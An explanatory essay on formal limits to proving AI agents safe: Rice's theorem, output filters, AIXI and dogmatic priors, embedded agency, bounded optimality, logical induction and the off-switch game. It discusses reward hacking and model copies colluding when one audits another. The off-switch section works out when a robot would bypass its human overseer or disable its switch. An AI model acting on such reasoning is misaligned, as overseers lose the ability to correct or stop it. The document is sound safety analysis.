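Even without traps, an engineer might want to restrict E as little as possible and prove that her agent can learn whatever patterns it meets. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines whether this is possible for the simplest kind of learning. A *predictor* is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The *complexity* of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Legg allows predictors unlimited time,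 memory and data.

His first result is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program is the predictor plus a few lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence that defeats it is the simple alternation 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor whose complexity is much less than n would therefore fail on a sequence that it was supposed to learn.

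Predictors this powerful exist, and they need to be only slightly more complex than n. Legg's construction runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs stop producing bits, so the predictor needs the number of programs that will keep going, and Legg builds that number in. No short program can calculate the number from n, because it would give a short predictor and contradict the first result.

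His second result is that a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules) that proves only true statements can't prove, for very large n, that a particular predictor learns everything up to complexity n. If it could, a search program could go through all possible proofs in turn, stop at the first one of this kind and print the predictor it is about. The program would have a fixed length, plus the few bits needed to write down n, which is only 20 bits if n is a million. Yet by the first result, the predictor would then have a complexity of about a million, so a program this short couldn't print it.

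Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of formal system, proofs become impossible when n is on the order of 1,000. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, so this limit is low. He concludes that researchers will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. He extends the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

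All this applies only to proofs that a predictor learns *everything* up to some complexity, and the difficulty comes from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, so a mild restriction on the sequences removes the obstacle. That predictor is impractical, because after 50 bits it could need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess. Legg thinks the restriction makes the problem trivial, and he would rather restrict the predictors as well and ask how fast they learn. You can prove that a program keeps to its payment limit without saying how much it can learn.

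An idealised agent does help here. Legg starts from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is short to state and describes a predictor that quickly learns any sequence a program can produce. No program can run this predictor, so the trick with the opposite guesses doesn't work on it, but nobody can use it either.

### Checking programs and writing checkable ones

Instead of proving how well an agent learns, the engineer could feed its code to an automatic checker. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. This result is called *Rice's theorem*.

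Legg's trick shows how the proof works. Suppose a checker could read any program's code and always report correctly whether the program will keep to the 1,000-dollar limit. A programmer could then write a payment program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the payment program's own code. If the result is "safe", the program pays out 2,000 dollars, and if the result is "unsafe", it pays nothing. Either way, the checker is wrong. Melo, Máximo and colleagues describe much the same construction in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

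Jilk derives a version for agents. For any viable G that excludes at least one history, no automated procedure can tell, for every agent, whether it always acts well. He adds that this doesn't rule out a proof by hand about a particular agent. For instance, an agent that never does anything obviously never pays out too much. Chips that multiply, like the sorting program, are reliable because engineers deliberately use designs they can understand, as Yudkowsky (2006) points out in a draft chapter on AI risk.

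Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour, not to properties of its structure. A checker can decide whether a program's description has more than 100 states, for example, by counting them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem doesn't in general settle whether a checker could recognise machines that are intelligent, contained or moral. Anyone who cites the theorem to argue that a safety property is undecidable should first show that the property concerns input-output behaviour.

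Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always finishes. If the input has L bits, a computer could in principle test the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs. For 20 bits that is about a million, which is easy. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, far too many to test.

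They therefore prefer a filter that checks each output before it leaves and replaces any bad one with something harmless. Jilk had earlier described a similar device, called a governor. The engineer then needs only one proof, about the filter. Without the filter, she would need a new proof after every change to the agent's code, and for an agent that learns, each proof would have to allow for everything the agent might ever observe.

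A filter that waits for the final output can fail too. A network that finishes every step can still run forever if another program keeps calling it, so there may never be a final output to check. Melo and colleagues prevent this by forcing the whole system to stop after a set number of steps.

A harder case is a system that rewrites its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that making a system finite only settles the question for that one system. He applies Rice's theorem again to show that no algorithm can tell, in general, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a narrow system, whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting automatic certificate. But this result, too, is about arbitrary rewrites. A payment program could relearn how to read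 invoices every night while its filter stayed locked, and the payment limit would still hold even as the program's behaviour changed. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a sacrifice of generality, though the finance director would probably be happy to accept it.

Jilk's most serious worry is that a filter can only inspect an agent's outputs, while people care about what happens afterwards. Working out which outputs do harm requires a model of the world and everyone in it. If the rule is "never kill a human", a list of ways to kill people will never be complete. If the rule is "never cause a death", someone has to define "cause".

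He also shows how easily a proof can be about the wrong part of an agent. Suppose the developers include a component that only outputs G for "I will act well" or B for "I will act badly", and build it to always output G. They can easily prove that it does, so they have an agent with "provably good intentions", even if the rest of the code does something terrible.

Jilk thinks people should stop talking about certainty when they discuss general AI. He has a good case for outcomes in the physical world, but a weaker one for a spending limit, where the output and the outcome are almost the same thing. He accepts that these methods may be useful in narrow applications.

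### Agreeing on many values

Someone also has to write G, and if it is supposed to capture everything people care about, they may have to give the machine a great deal of information. Nayebi (2026) calculates how much in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*.

In his model, N agents, some of them human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. For each objective, the world can be in up to D different states, and a function scores each state from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and so expect different scores. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective and every pair of agents,

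P(their expected scores differ by at most ε) > 1 − δ.

If ε is 0.05 and a person expects a plan to score 0.80 for privacy, the AI's own estimate has to be between 0.75 and 0.85, except with some small probability.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement takes at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives (M) doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents (N) quadruples it. The bound holds even for idealised agents that are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

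He takes this to show that encoding all human values is intractable, but the formula alone doesn't establish that. For one person, one AI, a million objectives and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27 million bits, or a little over 3 megabytes, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The number of bits becomes unmanageable only when the number of objectives is astronomical. If the world is described by 100 yes-or-no facts and every combination needs its own objective, there are about 10³⁰ objectives. Whether the task is tractable therefore depends largely on whether human values are like a list with a separate entry for every situation, or more like a modest number of concerns that people apply to situations as they come up. The theorem doesn't establish which is the case. It also guarantees only that *some* objectives and starting beliefs require this many bits, and people and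 AI systems may start out closer together.

The number of states, D, is more worrying. Nayebi shows that agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement, but his bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to D. For agents with limited computing power, his bounds grow exponentially with D. Even for two agents with one objective, shared starting beliefs and very loose tolerances (ε and δ both 1/2), his bound is roughly 10 to the power 10¹³ basic operations. That is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that the agents need that many.

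He does have a lower limit for agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about a state that comes up one time in a million, they need about a million samples before they can expect to find it, and the state can be far rarer than that. He infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a gap between its rewards and what people wanted, is "globally inevitable". The proof supports only the narrower claim that sampling can miss rare states where such gaps exist. Whether an agent reaches one of those states depends on the agent and its environment.

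Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values and concentrating tests on the most dangerous states. In related work, he proposes such a set of values for keeping an AI system open to correction.

### Where the restriction can go

Each of these theorems rules out a claim about *every* environment, sequence, program or set of values, so a proof has to restrict something. Using an idealised agent is one such restriction, because it replaces all the agents in A with a single one that is easy to reason about. This avoids Legg's first result, but not the problem of irreversible choices or Nayebi's bound. It also has a drawback that the other restrictions don't, because it leaves the company's actual program out of A.

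The finance director can have her proof without it if she puts a filter between the program and the bank. The filter adds up the payments it has let through since midnight and blocks any new payment that would take the total above 1,000 dollars. A can then contain every program, including networks that nobody understands. E contains any inbox, and any bank that sends only the payments the filter passes on. G is the set of histories in which no calendar day's total exceeds 1,000 dollars, and δ is zero. The proof is that the total starts each day at zero and the filter never lets through a payment that would take it past 1,000. This filter doesn't wait for the bank to confirm anything, so a slow bank makes no difference.

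The restriction is now on what the program can reach. It must have no other route to the money and no way to change the filter or its clock. Somebody has to check this by inspecting the company's systems.

The guarantee is also weak, since the program could still send 1,000 dollars a day to a swindler. The director would presumably prefer a proof that the program pays only the people the company owes. But a filter that enforced this would have to tell real debts from fake ones, which takes much the same judgement the program needs to do its job. To prove that anything has that judgement, the engineer needs a model of how it reasons.

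## Choosing the reasoner: unlimited or bounded

An engineer modelling how an agent reasons could start with AIXI, the most capable reasoner anyone has defined exactly. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, so its theorems are useful to the engineer only if something like them also holds for agents that can be run. Theorists have spent about twenty-five years trying to bring AIXI closer to real agents, and each attempt has lost part of what the theorems guarantee.

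### How AIXI chooses

For AIXI, an environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and returns *percepts*, each of which is an observation plus a reward. The program may use random bits. AIXI gives an environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its complexity, the same shortest-program length that Legg used. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe therefore gets four times the weight of one that takes 5. Adding up the weighted predictions of all computable environments gives the *mixture*

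ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where the a's are actions, the e's are percepts and m is the last step. At step t, AIXI picks the action aₜ for which

Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

is largest, where rₜ is the reward at step t. In words, AIXI works through every possible future. Where the environment moves, it averages over the percepts, and where it will move itself, it assumes that it will choose the best action.

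Suppose that one step remains and only two environments still fit what AIXI has observed. In the 3-bit environment, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. In the 5-bit environment, B gives a reward of 3 and A gives nothing. The 3-bit environment has four times the weight of the 5-bit one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI presses A.

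### A bound on prediction

The best theorem about the mixture concerns prediction and goes back to Solomonoff. Suppose the true environment μ produces a stream of bits. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and let q be the mixture's probability. Then, over the whole infinite stream,

expected total of (p − q)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ).

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the total is at most about 347 if μ takes 1,000 bits to describe.

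The bound holds because the mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so it assigns every stream at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns it. The natural logarithm of the mixture's probability is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2 below that of μ's, however long the stream is. By a standard inequality, a step with error p − q adds at least 2(p − q)² to this gap on average. Summing over steps and dividing by 2 gives the bound.

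An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the mixture can be wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, however long the stream. But the bound doesn't limit when these errors occur. A payment program that predicted this well could go three years without a serious error and then make one on the day a new kind of fraud appeared. The bound also grows with the complexity of the environment, reaching 347 million for one that takes a billion bits to describe.

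The proof makes three assumptions that no real system satisfies.

- The agent has unlimited computation. No program can calculate the mixture exactly, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy also ignores the cost of working things out. The rules of chess make a short program, but working out perfect play from them takes an enormous amount of computation.
- The true environment is on the agent's list, which is called *realizability*. If μ isn't in the mixture, it has no weight and the proof never starts.
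- The agent is outside its environment. AIXI's list contains only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable, so no world on the list has AIXI in it.

### Priors that ruin AIXI

AIXI also has to act, and no bound of this kind covers how well it acts. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and so do the starting weights, or *prior*. The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, since translating between languages adds a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can matter greatly for action.

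Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". They define an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Then they choose a language in which this environment has a very short description. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and their parameter ε is 0.1, AIXI starts out about 91% sure that deviating leads to zero reward forever, so it values any deviation at no more than about 0.09. It follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the two environments look the same to an agent that doesn't deviate. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

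If the policy guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, an AIXI with this prior is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The same trick can make "do nothing" score almost the maximum on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on that measure, which is true by definition, but only if the measure and the agent use the same language.

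Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural, but they are not far from ordinary ones. With ε at 0.01, a program needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. Those 7 bits raise Solomonoff's bound by only about 2.4, yet they are enough to make AIXI follow any computable policy as long as its expected reward stays above 1% of the maximum. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural. One attempt looked for languages that other languages can imitate with short programs, but it relied on a kind of average over all languages that does not exist.

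Leike and Hutter also show that *Pareto optimality* does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy some environment rewards its choices and punishes the alternatives. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a similar property for the universal predictor, but in that setting competing predictors face the same data.

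AIXI's forecasts of the rewards from its own policy still become accurate as it follows that policy. This guarantee doesn't extend to actions it never takes, so a dogmatic prior about those actions can last forever.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. The average performance of BayesExp, an agent that does this, approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever language its prior is based on. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so for a company with a bank account, this remedy may do more harm than the prior. An agent stuck in a trap can also meet this standard of performance, as it can any standard based only on the state the agent has ended up in.

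### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the third assumption. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees on a screen and controls with buttons. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it, so she is an *embedded agent*, and there is no comparable theory of her.

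Emmy doesn't interact with the world through a fixed screen and buttons. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Realizability therefore fails, and so does the first step of Solomonoff's proof. One answer is to replace the single probability distribution with a credal set, which is a set of distributions. Emmy can also rewrite herself, so she needs some way to know that the new Emmy will still want the same things. Finally, her parts can work against each other. If she builds a helper that only tries to make money, it may suggest profitable plans that wreck everything else she cares about.

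Even choosing an action becomes difficult, because the agent's action is one of the facts about the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only wants money. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. It ought to take the $10, but if it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

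Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." Suppose S had a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the $5, so "the agent takes the $10" would be false. In logic a false statement implies anything, so "if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" would be true, and so would S. The agent can therefore prove that *if* S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it.

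Some uncertainty doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Demski and Garrabrant have more hope for agents that sometimes try each action at random and so learn what it leads to. This requires the agent to face many similar choices, none of them fatal.

Today's AI agents are more like Alexei than one might expect. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a language model inside an ordinary program, the *runtime*. The model only produces text. The runtime turns the text into actions, stores the agent's memory and decides when to stop. The filter that limits a payment program to $1,000 a day would be part of the runtime, and it works because the model and the runtime are separate. But small changes to the runtime, such as a new prompt format, can change what the model does,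 so a theorem about a model in one runtime may not hold in another.

### Putting AIXI in its own world

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to treat its actions like any other event. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version called *joint AIXI*, which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict actions and percepts together, as if a single program had generated both. People had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

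Wyeth and Hutter's test environment copies each action back as the next percept. Ordinary AIXI has this environment in its mixture and soon learns it. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably sure that the next percept will be a copy. Its hypotheses must explain the actions too, and no program on the list produces those actions, so Wyeth and Hutter treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

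This result requires an uncomputable sequence of actions. Joint AIXI might never act that way, so nobody knows whether it would fail if it chose its own actions. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities partly fixes the problem. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. If they are 0.3 for a 0 and 0.5 for a 1, dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.375 and 0.625. With this rescaling, the mixture learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question.

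A more ambitious repair is to enlarge the list until it contains the agent. Game theorists found decades ago that this is difficult. Two players each keep a list of strategies the other might use, and each plays the best response to her own list. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes what the second player should do, and her new strategy may then be missing from the first player's list. Finding a large list that contains its own best responses is the *grain of truth problem*.

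Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which builds on a 2016 paper by some of the same people. They use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "will this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. An ordinary checker can't correctly predict a program that asks it what the program will do and then does the opposite. The reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering borderline questions at random. If such a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, the oracle in effect tosses a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer contradicts what it does.

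This device makes it possible to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game also come close to one if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acting as if it were true. All of this is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations, but there is no way to tell how good the current one is or when to stop and trust it. This is still a better result than anyone has for AIXI.

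Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and have the agent predict its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. This changes what it does in the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. On the usual analysis, a player should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But an agent that knows it is playing its exact copy can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. It then compares 3 points with 1, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues hope that AI systems built on the same model could coordinate in this way with very little communication, which is a worrying prospect when one copy of a model is used to audit another.

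Meulemans and colleagues prove that their embedded agents settle into a kind of equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be dogmatic, and embedding can make the dogmatism worse, because an agent may treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They acknowledge that the agents are incomputable, that all of them must consult the same oracle, and that the theory doesn't yet cover agents that safely rewrite themselves. A neural network that imitated this design would probably violate the realizability assumption, and nobody knows how quickly the benefits would fade.

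So the embedded theories remove one idealisation by making the agent part of the world, but they strengthen another by putting an impossible oracle in that world.

### The best program for a machine

All of these agents are modelled as if thinking used no time or other resources. The economist Herbert Simon objected to this assumption long before AIXI, because real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He wanted economists to study *bounded rationality*, including what an agent is like when "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival". He mostly studied *satisficing*, which means searching until you find an option that is good enough.

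Suppose a woman selling a car gets offers that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and waiting for each further offer costs her 2. If she holds an offer of r, the next one beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, and by (100 − r)/2 on average when it does. Waiting therefore gains her (100 − r)²/200 on average. At r = 80 this gain equals the cost of waiting, so she should accept the first offer of 80 or more. Simon's agent can have the best possible threshold, but somebody had to do this calculation to find it, and the theory doesn't account for that work.

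Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, argue that theorists should look for the best program rather than the best action or the best train of thought. A chess program that examines every line of play will eventually find the right move, but perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late. Letting the program first work out how much to think isn't a general solution, because that can be harder than the original problem. The designer can instead do this work once, in advance. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and an environment E if it is

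argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E),

where L is the finite set of programs that M can run and V is the expected score of program l. With finitely many programs, there is always a best one.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with a mail-sorting machine. Here is a simpler version with invented numbers. A fast method reads an address in 1 second and is right 70% of the time, and a slow method takes 3 seconds and is right 90% of the time. For half the letters, the next one arrives after 2.5 seconds, and for the other half, after 5 seconds. A letter with no answer before the next one arrives counts as an error.

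| Program | Letters sorted correctly | On a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fast method only | 70% | 70% |
| Slow method only | 45% | 90% |
| Fast method, then slow if time allows | 80% | 90% |

If these are the only three programs the machine can run, the third is bounded-optimal. This guarantee applies to a real machine and assumes nothing impossible, but it only compares the program with others the machine can run. The third program still sends a fifth of the letters to the wrong place, and a bounded-optimal payment program might pay swindlers every week because no program that fits on the machine does better. The engineer also has to know the environment well enough to calculate V. Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program efficiently for one simple class of machines, but a general-purpose computer can run far too many programs to compare.

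They therefore define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which borrows from the way computer scientists compare algorithms. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V(l, kM, E, n) ≥ V(l′, M, E, n).

Here n measures how complex the environment is, and kM is a version of M that runs k times faster. So in sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on the faster machine as any program does on the original one.

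This is much easier to prove and to build on. Suppose an engineer has a good program for every fixed time limit but doesn't know when the answer will be due. She can run the versions for 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in turn, keeping the latest answer. If the deadline comes after 30 seconds, the 8-second version has finished and the 16-second version needs one more second. On a machine four times as fast, the 32-second version would have finished too. If longer runs give better answers, her answer would then be at least as good as one from a program designed for exactly 30 seconds on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian use such programs, which work for any kind of time pressure, as building blocks for larger systems.

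The mail sorter example shows the drawback. On a machine twice as fast, the slow-only program gets 90%, which beats the best program's 80% on the original machine, so it passes the test with k = 2 for this environment. On the machine the post office owns, it gets 45%. A constant factor in speed is often harmless when there are no deadlines, but when there are, it may make the program fail. The company would need to know k and buy a machine that much faster.

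Limits on an agent can also change a theorem's conclusion. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, unlimited reasoners in equilibrium always defect. Neyman's theorem, which Russell and Subramanian cite as an early result of this type, shows that mostly cooperative equilibria exist when the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The result for unlimited reasoners therefore does not carry over to these players.

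### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

A program with limited time is also uncertain about things that follow from what it already knows. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every mathematical truth probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, gives an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

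The algorithm runs an imaginary market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each of a growing number of statements, and a share is worth 1 if the statement is true. The prices serve as probabilities. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. The traders are all the programs that decide what to buy and sell in a time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

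Suppose the market prices a statement at 0.3 and its negation at 0.5. A trader can buy one share of each for 0.8 and be sure of getting 1. If this kept happening, her profits would grow without limit and at no risk. The *logical induction criterion* rules this out by requiring that no fast trader can make unlimited possible gains while her possible losses stay below a fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs in some situation that the theorem prover hasn't yet excluded.

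To meet the criterion, the algorithm combines the traders into one firm, adding more of them each day and giving each a limited budget. It then looks for prices at which the firm can't gain much, raising a price if the firm would buy and lowering it if the firm would sell. If a trader could buy a fixed amount below 0.5 and sell a fixed amount from 0.5 upwards, no price would keep its possible gain small. Traders must therefore adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, which guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm finds prices that limit the firm's gain to 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so the firm can never gain more than 1 in total.

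Several results follow from this one criterion. The prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the market learns to price each one near 1 by the day it is listed, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If the digits of π at some very distant positions look random to every fast trader, the market learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10%. Unlike AIXI, the market is computable, though running it would be hopelessly slow.

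But there is no useful bound on how long any of this takes. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a fast trader can earn only a limited amount in a million days. No one could prove a general, computable deadline for the prices to settle. With such a deadline, a program could wait until the price of any statement was close to its final value, then answer "provable" if it was above one half and "refutable" otherwise. The program would answer for every statement and be right about every one that has a proof or a refutation, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for the usual axioms of arithmetic.

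Solomonoff's bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Logical induction limits neither the total nor the timing, so it can't support a claim about what a payment program will believe on a particular day. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent that uses it still needs a rule for acting on them.

Bounded optimality has the right form for someone who has to vouch for a particular machine, because it is about programs that the machine can run. The other models are better at describing what good reasoning would be like, but their theorems don't quantify how far a real program falls short of it.

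| Model | What it assumes | What it proves | What the proof loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unlimited computation; the true environment is on its list; the agent is outside the environment | A limit on total prediction error; accurate forecasts of the rewards from its own policy | Good actions under every choice of language; when the errors come |
| Joint AIXI | One program generates both actions and percepts; unlimited computation | With rescaled probabilities, it learns any deterministic environment | Random environments; how long learning takes |
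| Reflective and embedded AIXI | Every agent consults the same impossible oracle | The agent's list can include agents like itself; play approaches some form of equilibrium | A way to tell when an approximation is good enough; protection from dogmatic beliefs |
| Bounded optimality | A known machine, environment and score | No program on that machine has a higher expected score | Any absolute standard; an efficient search for the program, except in simple cases |
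| Asymptotic bounded optimality | The same, with environments that can become more complex | On a machine k times faster, the program matches any rival on the original machine in complex enough environments | Performance on the original machine and in simpler environments |
| Logical induction | A consistent theorem prover; a huge but finite amount of computation each day | No fast trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk; prices become coherent in the limit | Any date by which the prices are accurate; a rule for acting |

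## Testing an assumption by relaxing it: the off-switch game

If a proof is short enough, an engineer can find out how much a false assumption matters by changing that assumption alone, reworking the proof and checking whether the guarantee still holds. The off-switch game is a good example because its theorem can be proved in a few lines and researchers have been testing its assumptions since 2017.

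The game is about whether an AI system will let people switch it off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system would leave its off switch alone.

### Why the robot waits

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, such as paying an invoice, that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

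- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell the human what it plans and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0).

The robot wants whatever is best for the human. Suppose she is rational, so she lets it go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then gives U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting gives U and switching off gives 0, so neither can beat waiting for any value of U, and neither can beat it on average:

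E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So waiting is never worse for the robot. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the payment is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the bad payments. The extra 1 comes from the information her decision carries about U, which is the robot's only reason to defer to her. If lightning, instead of the human, triggered the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 4, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch.

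The proof assumes that the human never makes mistakes and knows everything relevant. It also assumes that asking her has no downside, that the robot can't learn about U in any other way, and that the game is played once. The list of moves is also an assumption, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a version in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. The robot must also already be trying to do what is best for the human, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem.

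### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 10 × e = 9 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 8, so the robot waits only if e, the human's error rate, is below 0.1. For example, waiting is worth 8.5 if she errs 5% of the time, so the robot defers, but only 7 if she errs 20% of the time, so the robot bypasses her.

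If the payment is good with probability p instead of 0.9, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. The robot therefore waits as long as e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the payment is bad (provided p is at least one half). A robot that is 99% sure of the payment tolerates an error rate of only 1%, and a robot that is certain tolerates none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

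The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a bad payment loses 50 instead of 10, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 9 − 14e, so the robot defers if the error rate is below about 36%.

The human's two possible mistakes affect the robot's choice very differently. Let f be the probability that she blocks a good payment, and m the probability that she lets a bad one through. In the original example, waiting is worth 9 − 9f − m and acting is worth 8. If she approves every payment, waiting is also worth 8, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. If she catches every bad payment but blocks more than about 11% of the good ones, acting is worth more and the robot stops deferring. The robot relies on its own estimate of her error rate, so it may bypass a perfect human if it wrongly thinks she errs 20% of the time.

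A constant error rate is crude, since people are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the human lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is near 0 she is almost perfect, and when it is very large she is tossing a coin. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is its best move exactly when

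σ² × (average slope of her response) > |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot).

The slope is how much more likely she is to allow the action when U rises by one unit. The left side is large when the robot is unsure of U and her choices depend strongly on U. The right side is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

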